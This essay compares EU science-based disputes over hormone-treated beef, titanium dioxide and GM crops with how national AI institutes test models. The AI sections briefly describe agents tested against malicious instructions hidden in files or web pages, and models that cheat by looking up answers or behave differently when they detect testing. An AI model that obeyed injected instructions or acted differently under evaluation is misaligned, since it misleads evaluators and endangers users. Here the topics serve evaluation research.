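The ban has also survived the trade negotiations of Donald Trump's second term. When the EU and the United States issued a joint statement in August 2025, the Commission called its food safety rules a "clear red line", as Food Safety News' *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S* (2025) reports. The EU made concessions on tariffs instead, including those on American lobster. The deal caps American tariffs at 15% and runs until 2029, according to the European Commission's *EU-US trade deal* (2026). Britain kept its own hormone ban when it made a separate deal with the United States, as Which?'s *Does the US-UK trade deal open the door for chlorinated chicken* explains.

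### Science to order, or protectionism exposed

Europe banned the hormones first and produced a suitable assessment afterwards. Its committee published the main opinion in 1999, while some of the 17 studies were still going on. It then considered reports from two other groups of scientists, one European and one British, and saw no need to change the opinion. In 2002 it decided that the final results of the studies did not justify a change either.

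The SPS Agreement encourages this sequence. If a government can keep a health measure only by giving a scientific reason, it will look for one, even if it acted mainly because voters wanted it to. It will pay for research on the dangers and have little reason to pay for research that might show the product is safe. A government that can't demonstrate a risk also has a reason to argue that the evidence is insufficient, because Article 5.7 may then let it keep the measure for a while. The Commission's one-sided question to EFSA about ractopamine fits this pattern.

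Peel thinks the underlying problem is that WTO judges have no agreed values for weighing trade against health. They turn to science because it looks neutral, and so try to use it to settle questions about acceptable risk that it can't settle. The later rulings against Europe's opponents suggest that judges can leave more of those questions to governments than Peel expected in 2004. But a government still has to express its objections as claims about danger.

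The timing doesn't prove that the studies were bad. The 1998 judges had told Europe what was missing, and paying for the research was an obvious way to supply it. Scientists can do honest work for a client who hopes for a particular result. But Europe could have made the committee's opinion more convincing by promising beforehand to lift the ban if the studies found no risk.

American farmers, less charitably, thought the ban was meant to protect European beef from cheaper competition, and that the demand for evidence had exposed this motive. Some facts support this view. Europe had a beef surplus when it passed the ban, and ministers didn't wait for Lamming's group to finish. Europe also let farmers feed pigs carbadox, an antibacterial drug that speeds up growth and was itself suspected of causing cancer. The 1997 panel thought this inconsistency pointed to a disguised trade barrier.

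The Appellate Body agreed that Europe couldn't justify treating carbadox more leniently, but overturned the finding of disguised protection. European farmers had to obey the ban too, and public anxiety about hormones was real. Nobody had suggested that European beef producers had lobbied for the ban. Europe later banned carbadox as well. The hormone ban has outlasted the old beef surplus by decades, and Europe has accepted limited imports of hormone-free American beef. Protectionism probably made the ban easier to pass, but it doesn't explain why Europeans have kept it for so long.

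The demand for science still did some good. It revealed that Europe had banned the meat without assessing the residues in it, and led Europe to study what happens when farmers misuse the hormones. But it couldn't settle whether Europeans should have to accept a tiny risk, or a farming method they disliked, for cheaper beef.

An AI treaty with the same rule would let governments restrict a foreign model only after an assessment showed it was dangerous. A government worried about jobs, or about depending on a foreign company, would have to find a danger and might fund evaluators to look for one. It might be better to let governments give their other reasons openly and compensate the countries that lose trade, which is roughly what Europe ended up doing with its beef quota.

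### Titanium dioxide in court

Scientific findings can also acquire legal force inside the EU, where classifying a chemical may automatically create duties. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and many other products. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) describes how a disagreement about a study of the pigment led to nine years of argument.

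In 2016 France's food and environmental safety agency proposed that the EU classify the pigment titanium dioxide as a presumed cause of cancer when inhaled. The next year the European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment supported the weaker category of "suspected" cause. The European Commission adopted that weaker classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% very fine particles.

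Under EU law this was a finding about the hazard, and the Commission didn't have to show that anyone was inhaling enough powder to become ill. Yet the finding had immediate consequences. Manufacturers had to put a cancer warning on the powders, European Coatings reports. EU cosmetics law also bans ingredients in the "suspected" category unless another scientific committee finds them safe.

Manufacturers and users of the pigment therefore had good reason to attack the science, and they went to the EU's General Court. The argument was mainly about a study of rats that had breathed in large amounts of titanium dioxide dust. If dust fills the lungs faster than they can clear it, the overload itself can lead to tumours. The committee used the density of single particles to estimate how much space the dust took up in the rats' lungs. But particles clump together with gaps between them, and at half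 the density, the same mass of dust fills twice the space. So the rats' lungs might have been more overloaded than the committee thought, which would make the study a poor guide to ordinary exposure.

In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification because of this mistake. It also held that the pigment did not have the "intrinsic" ability to cause cancer that the law required. France and the Commission appealed. According to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice upholds decision annulling harmonized classification and labeling*, they argued that the lower court had misread the phrase "intrinsic properties" and exceeded its power to review the decision.

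The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, partly agreed in August 2025. It said the General Court should not have decided for itself which density was right, because that needed a scientific assessment. But it upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered everything relevant to the study. The court did not examine whether the pigment has an intrinsic ability to cause cancer, since the faulty assessment was enough to decide the case. European Coatings nevertheless describes the ruling as confirming that the pigment has no such ability.

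The judges were right to insist that the committee consider the clumping, and a court case was a useful way to uncover the mistake. But companies are much more likely to go to court over a hazard finding if it costs them money. The EU AI Act creates a similar incentive. The developer of a model above the Act's computing threshold has extra duties, but can try to avoid them by persuading the Commission that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

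## Genetically modified crops: accepted assessments, refused approvals

In the hormone dispute, European governments had to present their objections as health risks because the SPS Agreement allowed few others. Governments that disliked genetically modified (GM) crops faced a similar constraint under the EU's own law. EFSA would find a crop safe, and many governments would still refuse to approve it. A government that wanted to stop the crop from being grown in its country had to argue that EFSA had missed a danger. In 2015 the EU changed the law so that governments could give other reasons for banning cultivation.

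Much of the argument has been about maize. MON810, a maize from the American company Monsanto, carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), so the plant makes a protein that kills the caterpillars that eat it. Other GM crops survive a weedkiller that kills the weeds around them.

### From application to decision

A company needs approval before it can sell a GM crop in the EU, whether for growing or for food and animal feed:

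1. The company sends a national authority a dossier of studies on the new gene, the plant's composition and its possible effects on people, animals and the environment.
2. EFSA assesses the dossier with help from national scientific bodies and publishes an opinion.
3. The Commission drafts a decision. It may consider "other legitimate factors" as well as EFSA's opinion.
4. Officials from the member states vote on the draft in a standing committee. Under the rules since November 2014, a qualified majority takes 55% of the countries, with 65% of the EU's population.
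5. If the draft fails to win a qualified majority, the Commission can take it to an appeal committee of more senior national representatives. A qualified majority against the draft there defeats it.
6. If there is no qualified majority either way, the result is "no opinion", and the Commission decides.

The Commission has less freedom at the last step than it seems to. According to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), the Commission couldn't leave an application undecided indefinitely and had no legally safe way to use the "other legitimate factors" to ban a product throughout the EU when EFSA considered it safe. So when governments deadlocked over food and feed, the Commission normally approved the product.

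The EU has been much slower to approve crops for growing. In 2001 the company Pioneer applied to have its 1507 maize grown in Europe. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had failed to act on the application, and governments were still voting on it in 2017.

### How often governments followed the science

An annex to the European Commission's review lists 66 votes on GM food and feed, taken by ministers or the appeal committee between 2004 and early 2015. The scientific opinions were favourable, but none of the votes produced a qualified majority. More countries voted for approval than against it in 45 of them, more voted against in 16, and five were tied. Across all 66 votes, governments supported approval 45% of the time, opposed it 41% of the time, and abstained or were absent 14% of the time.

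| Year | Crop and use | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON810 maize, for growing | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2007 | Amflora potato, for growing | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 2011 | 1507 maize, for food and feed | 17 | 9 | 1 |
| 2014 | 1507 maize, for growing (informal vote) | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| 2015 | MON1445 cotton, for food and feed | 10 | 16 | 2 |

Only the 1998 vote reached a qualified majority. The 2011 vote came close, with 1507 maize getting 251 of the 255 votes it needed. Countries then had between 3 and 29 votes each, roughly according to population. Deadlock is rare in other fields. In 2012 the EU's standing committees voted 1,946 times on all subjects, and only 82 votes (about 4%) ended without an opinion.

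*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) analysed the votes from 2003 to 2015. It found one qualified majority in 61 standing committee votes and none in 57 votes at the higher level. The Commission's review reports none in the standing committee either. A vote depended mainly on which country was casting it. At the higher level, Austria always opposed approval and the Netherlands always supported it. The type of crop, its new trait and its intended use made no apparent difference.

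If governments had been weighing EFSA's findings one crop at a time, their votes should have varied more with the crop. This doesn't prove that their objections had nothing to do with science, because a government that distrusted EFSA's methods in general would also have opposed every crop. The intended use probably matters more than Smart and colleagues found, because they had very few votes on growing crops to analyse. For example, 1507 maize won 17 votes to 9 as food and feed but lost 19 to 5 as a crop to be grown in Europe.

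Governments also risked little by voting no. The EU imported over 60% of its plant protein in 2013, mostly as soya from countries where nearly all of the crop was GM. A speaker in the European Parliament (2015) pointed out that farmers fed this soya to their animals even in countries that voted against GM products. A government could oppose a new GM soybean to please its voters, knowing that the Commission would probably approve it and that farmers would still get their feed.

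### The case at the World Trade Organization

In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the general halt in approvals, the delays to particular products, and national bans on crops that the EU had already approved. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had nine such bans between them, according to *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* by the Global Farmer Network, a group that supports the technology.

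The panel reported in September 2006. WTO (2006) summarises its findings:

| What the EU or its members did | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| General moratorium, June 1999 to August 2003 | It existed, although the EU denied it, and caused undue delay |
| Delays to 27 particular products | Undue delay for 24 of them |
| National bans on approved crops | All broke the SPS Agreement, because none rested on a proper risk assessment |

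According to InforMEA, the panel treated the moratorium as a decision about procedure, not as a health measure that needed its own scientific justification. The EU lost that part of the case because it had been slow. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. The EU also argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law. In its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the panel noted that lawyers still disagreed about this and declined to settle it.

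The national bans raised the scientific question more directly. Austria had banned MON810, citing experiments which suggested that Bt maize might harm insects other than pests. In one, monarch butterfly caterpillars ate pollen from a different variety of Bt maize. In another, predatory lacewings ate a liquid diet containing the Bt protein. The lacewing researchers had said that they needed field trials before drawing ecological conclusions. The panel found that Austria had identified possible harms (hazard identification, in the Red Book's terms) but had not evaluated how likely they were.

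The EU couldn't easily argue that there was too little evidence, because its own scientists had found enough to assess the same crops. Howse and Horn point out in *European Communities* that the EU's trade lawyers had to persuade the panel that the EU's own regulators had judged the science badly. The shared assessment therefore made it harder for the countries that used it to defend a more cautious decision.

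Howse and Horn thought the panel should have been more open to scientific disagreement. Some of the bans followed a serious reassessment of the evidence, even if public opinion had prompted the reassessment. Howse and Horn considered the scientific challenge to Bt176 maize, which carried an antibiotic resistance gene, much stronger than the challenge to T25 maize. They also expected the GM case to matter less after the 2008 hormones ruling, in which the Appellate Body was more tolerant of minority views.

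The panel left governments another route by accepting that a single law could have both a health purpose and another purpose, such as an ethical one, and that only the health purpose needed scientific support. Howse and Horn noted that, oddly, a country could then ban non-kosher meat more easily than meat it believed to be poisonous. A measure based on a sincere ethical objection to GM crops might have survived at the WTO if it met the other trade rules, but EU law gave member states no way to act on such an objection.

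### Farming and politics argued as safety

People opposed GM crops for many reasons. Organic farmers and beekeepers worried about pollen from neighbouring fields. Others disliked the patents that let a few large companies control seeds, or had stopped trusting official reassurance after BSE. But a government could ban an approved crop only if it had scientific evidence of a serious risk. By 2015 nine countries had bans on growing MON810. The Commission wrote in its review that the issues governments raised when opposing approvals were "most often not based on scientific considerations".

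In January 2008 the chairman of a French advisory committee, a senator, announced that the committee had "serious doubts" about MON810. Twelve of the committee's 15 scientists objected that their report didn't use those words. France banned the crop the next month anyway. EFSA found no new evidence of danger in the French documents. France's highest administrative court struck down the ban in 2011 and a new one in 2013. The government's environmental advisers had real questions about insects and pollen, but the ban was also part of a political bargain with environmental groups.

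The other member states were more sympathetic to national bans than the WTO was. In 2009, ministers rejected by a qualified majority the Commission's proposal to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans. Their governments supported a member state's freedom to refuse a crop, even though they could never agree on whether to approve one.

Some objections about farming were scientific rather than political. In British trials published in 2003, researchers compared weedkiller-tolerant crops with ordinary ones on working farms. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, and fewer of the bees and butterflies that depend on weeds. GM maize fields had more weeds than ordinary maize fields, where farmers used a harsher weedkiller. These differences came from the spraying rather than from eating or touching the plant, so an assessment of the plant alone would have missed them.

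Critics made this kind of complaint about EFSA, saying that it relied on companies' studies, compared a GM plant with its ordinary counterpart in too few respects, and paid too little attention to weedkillers, long-term effects and differences between regions. In December 2008 environment ministers from all the member states asked for a broader assessment of environmental effects. Some supporters of the technology also thought the assessments were too narrow, but because they left out the benefits.

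EFSA replied that the comparison with an ordinary plant was only a starting point, and that its experts investigated any important difference they found. It considered independent studies as well as the companies' own. Other experts assessed weedkillers under separate laws, and lawmakers had not asked EFSA to judge patents or the future of small farms. EFSA also changed its methods. Its new guidance in 2010 asked companies for more evidence about long-term effects and the different environments in which farmers would grow a crop. Austria's case had lacked an estimate of likelihood, and in 2011 EFSA produced one for the effect of 1507 maize pollen on butterflies. It advised protective measures, such as borders of ordinary maize, where very sensitive species lived near large plantings.

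Some of the pressure on EFSA to change its methods had a weaker scientific basis. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported that rats developed more tumours after eating NK603, a GM maize, for two years. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, from a strain that often gets tumours in old age. EFSA rejected the study, and the journal later retracted it. In 2013 the EU nevertheless made 90-day rat feeding studies compulsory for most new applications, although EFSA had wanted them only when there was a particular reason for concern. Publicly funded researchers later fed NK603 to rats for up to two years and found no harm.

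Millstone might approve of how the EU made this change, because lawmakers openly told the assessors what evidence to require. But another rat study was unlikely to reassure people if their real objection was to Monsanto owning the seed.

### Refusing without a safety reason

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave governments a more direct way to refuse. EFSA would still assess each crop and the EU would still approve it, but a country could keep it out of its own fields in either of two ways:

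- While the EU was considering a crop, a government could ask the company to leave that country out of its application. The government didn't have to give a reason, and the company could refuse.
- If the company refused, or the crop already had approval, the government could ban it for reasons such as land use, farming policy or economic effects. The reasons could not contradict the EU's environmental assessment.

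A temporary rule let governments make the first kind of request for MON810 and for crops already awaiting a decision. By March 2017, 17 of the 28 member states had opted out completely and two more had done so for part of their territory, according to DW's *EU nations vote against GM crops* (2017). *Decentralising competences in multi-level systems* found that governments were less likely to opt out where the public was more supportive of GM crops. When governments share an assessment but decide separately, their decisions should differ for reasons like public opinion.

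The opt-out had a precedent in Norway, which follows many EU rules without being a member. Roger's *In the Public Interest?* notes that Norway could already refuse GM crops on social grounds.

Governments still disagreed in Brussels. In March 2017 they voted on whether to allow the growing of three maizes, MON810, 1507 and Bt11. More countries opposed each of them than supported it, and there was again no qualified majority. Most of the opponents had already opted out, and the Commission confirmed that nobody could grow these crops in a country that had done so. Support had risen a little. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* notes that more countries favoured approval in January 2017 than in February 2014. Smart and colleagues had predicted in 2015 that the new law would probably not end the deadlock.

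One explanation is that the law still required a collective vote. A minister who had promised voters to oppose GM crops would have struggled to justify voting for one, even one that could be grown only in other countries. Germany abstained, and Harald Ebner, a Green member of its parliament, accused the government of "passing the buck". The EU might have had less conflict if it had shared EFSA's opinion but let each country issue its own approvals. The Commission had considered this and preferred a single system, to protect everyone equally and keep the common market intact.

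The scientific dispute didn't end either. In 2015 the Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed, and the European Parliament rejected it by 577 votes to 75. Many members feared that it would break up the common market and leave farmers without feed. The Greens/EFA group, which opposed GM crops, complained that the opt-outs would be legally uncertain and that the proposal failed to fix a "flawed risk assessment process". The group still wanted to change the risk assessment, even though the proposal offered a political way to refuse GM products. *Controversy first* (Mampuys and Poort, 2019) traces the disagreement over GM crops to political, social and cultural differences as well as safety, and concludes that the 2015 law on growing GM crops had limited success.

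The opt-out let 19 countries turn down a crop, in all or part of their territory, without having to claim that EFSA was wrong. But it was an easy test of whether countries can share the science and decide separately. MON810 was the only GM crop approved for growing, it covered 1.5% of the EU's maize land in 2013, and more than nine-tenths of it was in Spain. Monsanto had already announced that it was giving up most of its attempts to get new crops approved for growing in Europe. The companies did not contest the governments' requests, so no government had to defend its reasons in court. A national ban on planting also mostly works, because maize stays in its field apart from some pollen and spilled seed, whereas a country can't keep out a foreign cyberattack by forbidding its own companies to use an AI model.

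### The new rules for gene-edited plants

Since then the dispute has moved to new genomic techniques (NGTs), which Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) describes as modern precision breeding methods. NGTs can alter a plant's own genes, often without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM rules covered such plants, and in 2023 the Commission proposed looser rules.

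Governments again had trouble agreeing. In June 2024, Euronews reported, 18 countries supported a compromise, but they had 62% of the EU's population, short of the 65% they needed. Six countries planned to vote against it, and three, including Germany, planned to abstain. This time governments could keep changing the text, and they adopted it in April 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced the final vote in June. The law came into force in July, and most of it will apply from July 2028.

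| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with a few changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced | Those with larger or more complicated changes |
| Before sale | Authorities check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and approval under the GM rules |
| Can a country refuse to grow it? | No | Yes |

Lawmakers made some of the political choices openly this time. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains that plants that tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide can't be NGT-1, however small the genetic change. That exclusion is mainly a decision about what kind of farming to encourage. The law also lets companies patent NGT plants but includes safeguards meant to keep seeds affordable and available to farmers. People who worried about ownership could therefore argue about patents without having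 to claim that the plants were unsafe.

But scientists disagreed about the boundary between the categories. The French food safety agency said that the proposed criteria had too little scientific basis, because you can't tell what a plant's genetic changes do from their number and size. EFSA replied in July 2024 that the same kinds and numbers of changes also arise in nature and in ordinary breeding, so the risks should be similar. Both points can be true, because EFSA was comparing NGT-1 plants as a group with ordinary plants, while the French agency was worried about individual plants that might be exceptions. The EU AI Act's computing threshold has a similar weakness, because individual AI models might be exceptions too.

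Inf'OGM, a French publication critical of GM crops, says the new law deregulates the vast majority of the planned plants. That is a fair description of NGT-1 plants, which will need neither a safety assessment under the GM rules nor a vote of the member states. This will lead to fewer deadlocks, but a government that objects to an NGT-1 plant will have no right to opt out. Its best remaining argument may be that the plant doesn't meet the genetic criteria for NGT-1.

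## What national AI evaluators can agree on

European governments had an EFSA opinion on each GM crop before they argued about it. For AI models, they mostly have test scores, often from a national AI institute, and two good institutes can get very different scores from the same model. Sometimes one has made a mistake, which they can find by comparing their work. The scores can also differ because the institutes made different but valid choices about how to test the model.

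### One model, two verdicts

Suppose two governments want to know whether a new AI model could help criminals break into companies' computers, and each asks its own institute to test the model. Even if both institutes are honest and competent, they have to make a series of judgements before they can give a verdict.

Both begin with a *scenario* in which a gang with moderate technical skill wants to break into many small companies. A government more worried about foreign spies would need harder tests, because expert spies gain little from a model that can only do what they can already do. Choosing which attackers to worry about is largely a policy decision.

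The institutes then choose the *tasks*, 50 puzzles in which the model has to break into a small computer system and find a hidden line of text. Software can mark the answers, which keeps the test cheap. But every puzzle has a solution and nobody is defending the system, so a high score doesn't prove that the model could break into a real company's systems.

They differ in *elicitation*. The first institute gives the model one attempt at each of the 50 tasks, and the model solves 18, or 36%. The second allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, a measure called pass@10. By this measure, the model solves 31 tasks, or 62%.

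Both scores are correct. If the model had a 36% chance of solving every task, ten independent attempts would almost always have been enough:

1 − 0.64^10 = 0.99, or about 49 tasks out of 50

It solved only 31 tasks, so some must be much harder for it than others. It solves some reliably and others occasionally, and it probably has little chance of solving the remaining 19.

Which score is more useful depends on the scenario. A gang looking for software flaws can run the model ten times and keep whichever attack works. An intruder in a well-guarded network might set off an alarm with the first failed attempt. A novice trying to grow a dangerous virus is also closer to the one-attempt case, because they couldn't tell which of ten answers was right.

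The institutes need a *baseline* to interpret either score. Suppose computing students solve 12 of the tasks in one attempt each, and an older model that anyone can download solves 16. The new model's score of 18 looks worrying compared with the students' score, but it is only two tasks better than the older model's, so keeping the new model off the market would achieve little.

Finally, both governments have decided to act if a model can solve half the tasks. Nobody based this *threshold* on the chance of a real break-in. The first institute reports that the model is below the threshold, and the second reports that it is above.

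With only 50 tasks, chance also affects the scores. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to just under 50% for the first score, and from about 48% to 74% for the second. The verdict therefore also depends on how each government treats uncertainty and whether it adds a safety margin.

| Rule for acting | One attempt: 36% | Ten attempts: 62% |
|---|---|---|
| The score is above 50% | Don't act | Act |
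| The whole interval is above 50% | Don't act | Don't act |
| The score is above 35% (a margin of 15 points) | Act | Act |

The middle rule requires strong proof and may miss a danger. The bottom rule allows for a higher score later, after better elicitation or an update, but produces more false alarms. Choosing between them means weighing these two kinds of error, a problem known as inductive risk. Toxicologists have a conventional safety factor of 100 for this purpose, but AI evaluators have no agreed margin.

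If both institutes publish their scores with the number of attempts, the governments can see that their experts don't disagree about the model.

### When three countries tested Llama

The Network, which brings national AI institutes together, has run joint tests partly to find out how much such choices matter. It began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

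Just before its first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model made by Meta. Under its old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading questions, some with no answer in the text | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

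The maths scores are percentages of correct answers. Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final result.

The reading scores combine how much of the right answer the model gave with how much of its answer was right. The teams deliberately wrote different instructions for this test. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two kept theirs basic. Since the difference wasn't a mistake to correct, the teams discussed the trade-offs and reported how performance varied with the method. If a government had set a threshold of 80, only the American team would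 have found that the model reached it.

Both tests were old and easy, and by then good models scored similarly on them. The institutes knew this and chose the tests to practise working together. Even so, three expert teams had to compare code before they could agree on the results of a school maths test.

### Where annotators and countries differ

The next exercise, led by Singapore, tested how well two open models refused harmful requests in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists every current member except the United States as a participant. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics including crime, privacy and copyright. Both people and another AI model then marked each answer as acceptable or not.

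Annotators in different countries sometimes marked similar answers differently. When the models explained how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to use, but the English annotator didn't. Canada's team found that Canadian law made some of the copyright questions invalid. T. S. Eliot's work had been out of copyright there since 2016, so a request to copy *The Waste Land* was no longer a request to break the law.

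The marking instructions also contained a policy choice. One answer explained how to make fake videos of a public figure but added a warning against misuse. The Cantonese annotator marked it acceptable, as the instructions required, but called that definition of "acceptable" questionable.

These disagreements were fairly rare. In more than 80% of the cases where an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different marks, the model had actually given different answers. Countries can probably share most of the marking and argue about the borderline cases.

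The AI grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. On one Japanese set of 800 answers, the grader passed 59 of the 111 that people found unacceptable. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. A grader that errs only in this direction makes every model look safer than people think it is.

### Testing agents

An AI agent plans and uses tools, for example to read files or send email, as well as answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents by the same nine members. The United States is again not listed, though the others used its version of one hacking test.

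Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of private information. Annotators could not always agree on what safe behaviour was, such as whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted that as a failure, but some AI graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the two AI graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average.

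A better score could also be misleading. When someone hid malicious instructions in a file or web page, the agents often resisted them better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected this was because the agents were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The UK led the hacking tests, and Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran them on two open models. They used two collections of puzzles, Intercode and the harder Cybench. In one set of runs the average success rates were:

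| | Intercode | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 67.5% | 10.5% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 8.2% |

If the threshold were 50%, both models would cross it on Intercode and neither would come close on Cybench. The choice of puzzles affected the score more than anything else the teams varied, including the instructions, the tools and the amount of text the agents could produce.

The teams gave the agents ten attempts at each puzzle. On Intercode, Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the puzzles, and Model F did so on 57%. The invented example's gap between one attempt and ten is therefore quite realistic.

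Some failures may have been the testers' fault. A search for phrases that suggest technical trouble, such as missing files or broken connections, found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Four of ten attempts at one puzzle failed because it gave the wrong name for a file. Seah and colleagues also found that making the output more random lowered one model's performance and hardly affected the other's, but their detailed analysis and their list of main findings name different models as the one that did worse.

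Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since tried more realistic tasks, testing whether agents leaked data during 12 routine jobs, such as helping a new employee get started. The two institutes agreed on the main features of the test beforehand, but still warned that people and AI graders might reach inconsistent results because of "differing opinions on a task and its context".

### A new name and a shared method

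The Network dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, as the American and British institutes had done. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the Network also "re-focused its work on strengthening the science" of evaluation. The new name probably made cooperation easier, because a government that opposes AI regulation may still want accurate measurements.

In February 2026 the members announced that they agreed evaluators should say what a test is for, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, check the results for faults, and report how uncertain those results are. They left open whether an evaluation should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm.

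In July, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned this agreement into detailed guidance. *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software or another AI model to mark the answers. It builds heavily on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, so the United States has influenced the common method even though it missed two of the joint exercises.

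Much of the advice would have prevented trouble in those exercises. Evaluators should try a test on a few tasks first, read the transcripts of failed attempts, and compare an AI grader's marks with people's. They should watch for models that cheat by looking up the answers, or that behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. They should also use different tasks for improving their instructions and for producing the final score, just as a teacher keeps exam questions out of practice lessons.

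Keeping the tasks separate leaves fewer for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks to improve the instructions and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. With 50 tasks, the score would rest on at most 15. If the model solved nine of those (60%), the 95% interval would run from about 36% to 80%, which is too wide to show much about the model's ability. An institute with so few tasks would do better to find more.

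The guidance leaves room for different choices on elicitation. It recommends scoring every model in the same way, but lets evaluators vary the instructions if they are trying to find out the most a model can do, because "the purpose of the evaluation shapes every decision that follows." The American and British teams could therefore both have followed it in 2024 and still got different scores on the reading test, 82.7 and 73.3. The two invented institutes could also follow it and reach opposite verdicts, though their reports would have to show why.

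The guidance also puts "the interpretation of results" out of scope. It sets no threshold for when a score is too good. If the aim is to share the science and leave decisions to governments, this looks like a success. Ten governments with very different policies agreed on a method, and each can still draw its own conclusions from the results.

But the guidance also leaves out a lot of the science. It doesn't cover how to build a test, how easily people can get around a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or whether a model helps real people do something dangerous. It mentions agents only in passing, although UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to give them particular attention next. The members sensibly started with the kind of test that was easiest to agree on, but governments need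 to know more than a score before they can make decisions.

### How much testing is enough

Ten attempts at each task cost up to ten times as much as one, and a more realistic test can cost far more. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) considers how much testing the EU can reasonably demand from a company. EU law requires regulators to act proportionately. They shouldn't demand an expensive test if a cheaper one would be at least as informative, and the burden of a test mustn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

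Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it points the model to the part of the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and seems to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require another test only if the model did well.

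The regulator still has to decide when to stop testing. Mougan and colleagues conclude that this decision requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment", because the regulator must weigh what a test might reveal against the trouble it causes. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, which may have to make that judgement, though they were writing in a personal capacity. A government with no duty to be proportionate could reasonably test for longer, and might find abilities in a model that the EU had missed.

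France's AI institute suggests, in UK AISI's summary, that evaluators with limited resources ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. If a government would act at either 36% or 62%, it doesn't need the other nine attempts. But evaluators can know this only if they have talked to the people who will decide, as the National Academies recommended in 2009.

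### From a score to a risk

A government that knows a model solves 62% of a set of hacking puzzles doesn't yet know how much damage to expect, because the damage also depends on the attackers and their targets. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, says that capability tests "do not constitute direct measures of risk".

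One method that Jackson and colleagues describe breaks a danger like this into parts:

Yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose that, without the model, 100 gangs each attack twice a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The damage is $20 million a year. Two groups of experts then look at the same test score and estimate what the gangs would do with the model.

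| | Attacks per gang | Chance of success | Yearly damage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 2 | 5% | $20 million | |
| With the model, first group | 3 | 8% | $48 million | $28 million |
| With the model, second group | 2.5 | 6% | $30 million | $10 million |

If a precaution costs $20 million a year and would prevent the whole increase, it is worth the money under the first group's estimate but not under the second's. The groups agree about what the model can do, but they have no formula for converting a score on puzzles into a change in gangs' behaviour. Researchers ask experts for a range for each part of the estimate, then run many simulations to calculate the combined uncertainty. Some have also tried using AI models in place of the experts.

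The parts may also affect each other, and with ten parts there are 45 pairs to consider. For example, an AI model that makes hacking easier might attract beginners, which would raise the number of attacks but lower the success rate. Most current risk models treat the parts as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified.

Past incidents are of limited help because reports often leave out whether the attackers used AI. As AI use spreads, attacks made without it are also becoming harder to find for comparison. Experts haven't agreed on how to structure these risk models, so two institutes that built different ones might struggle to compare their results.

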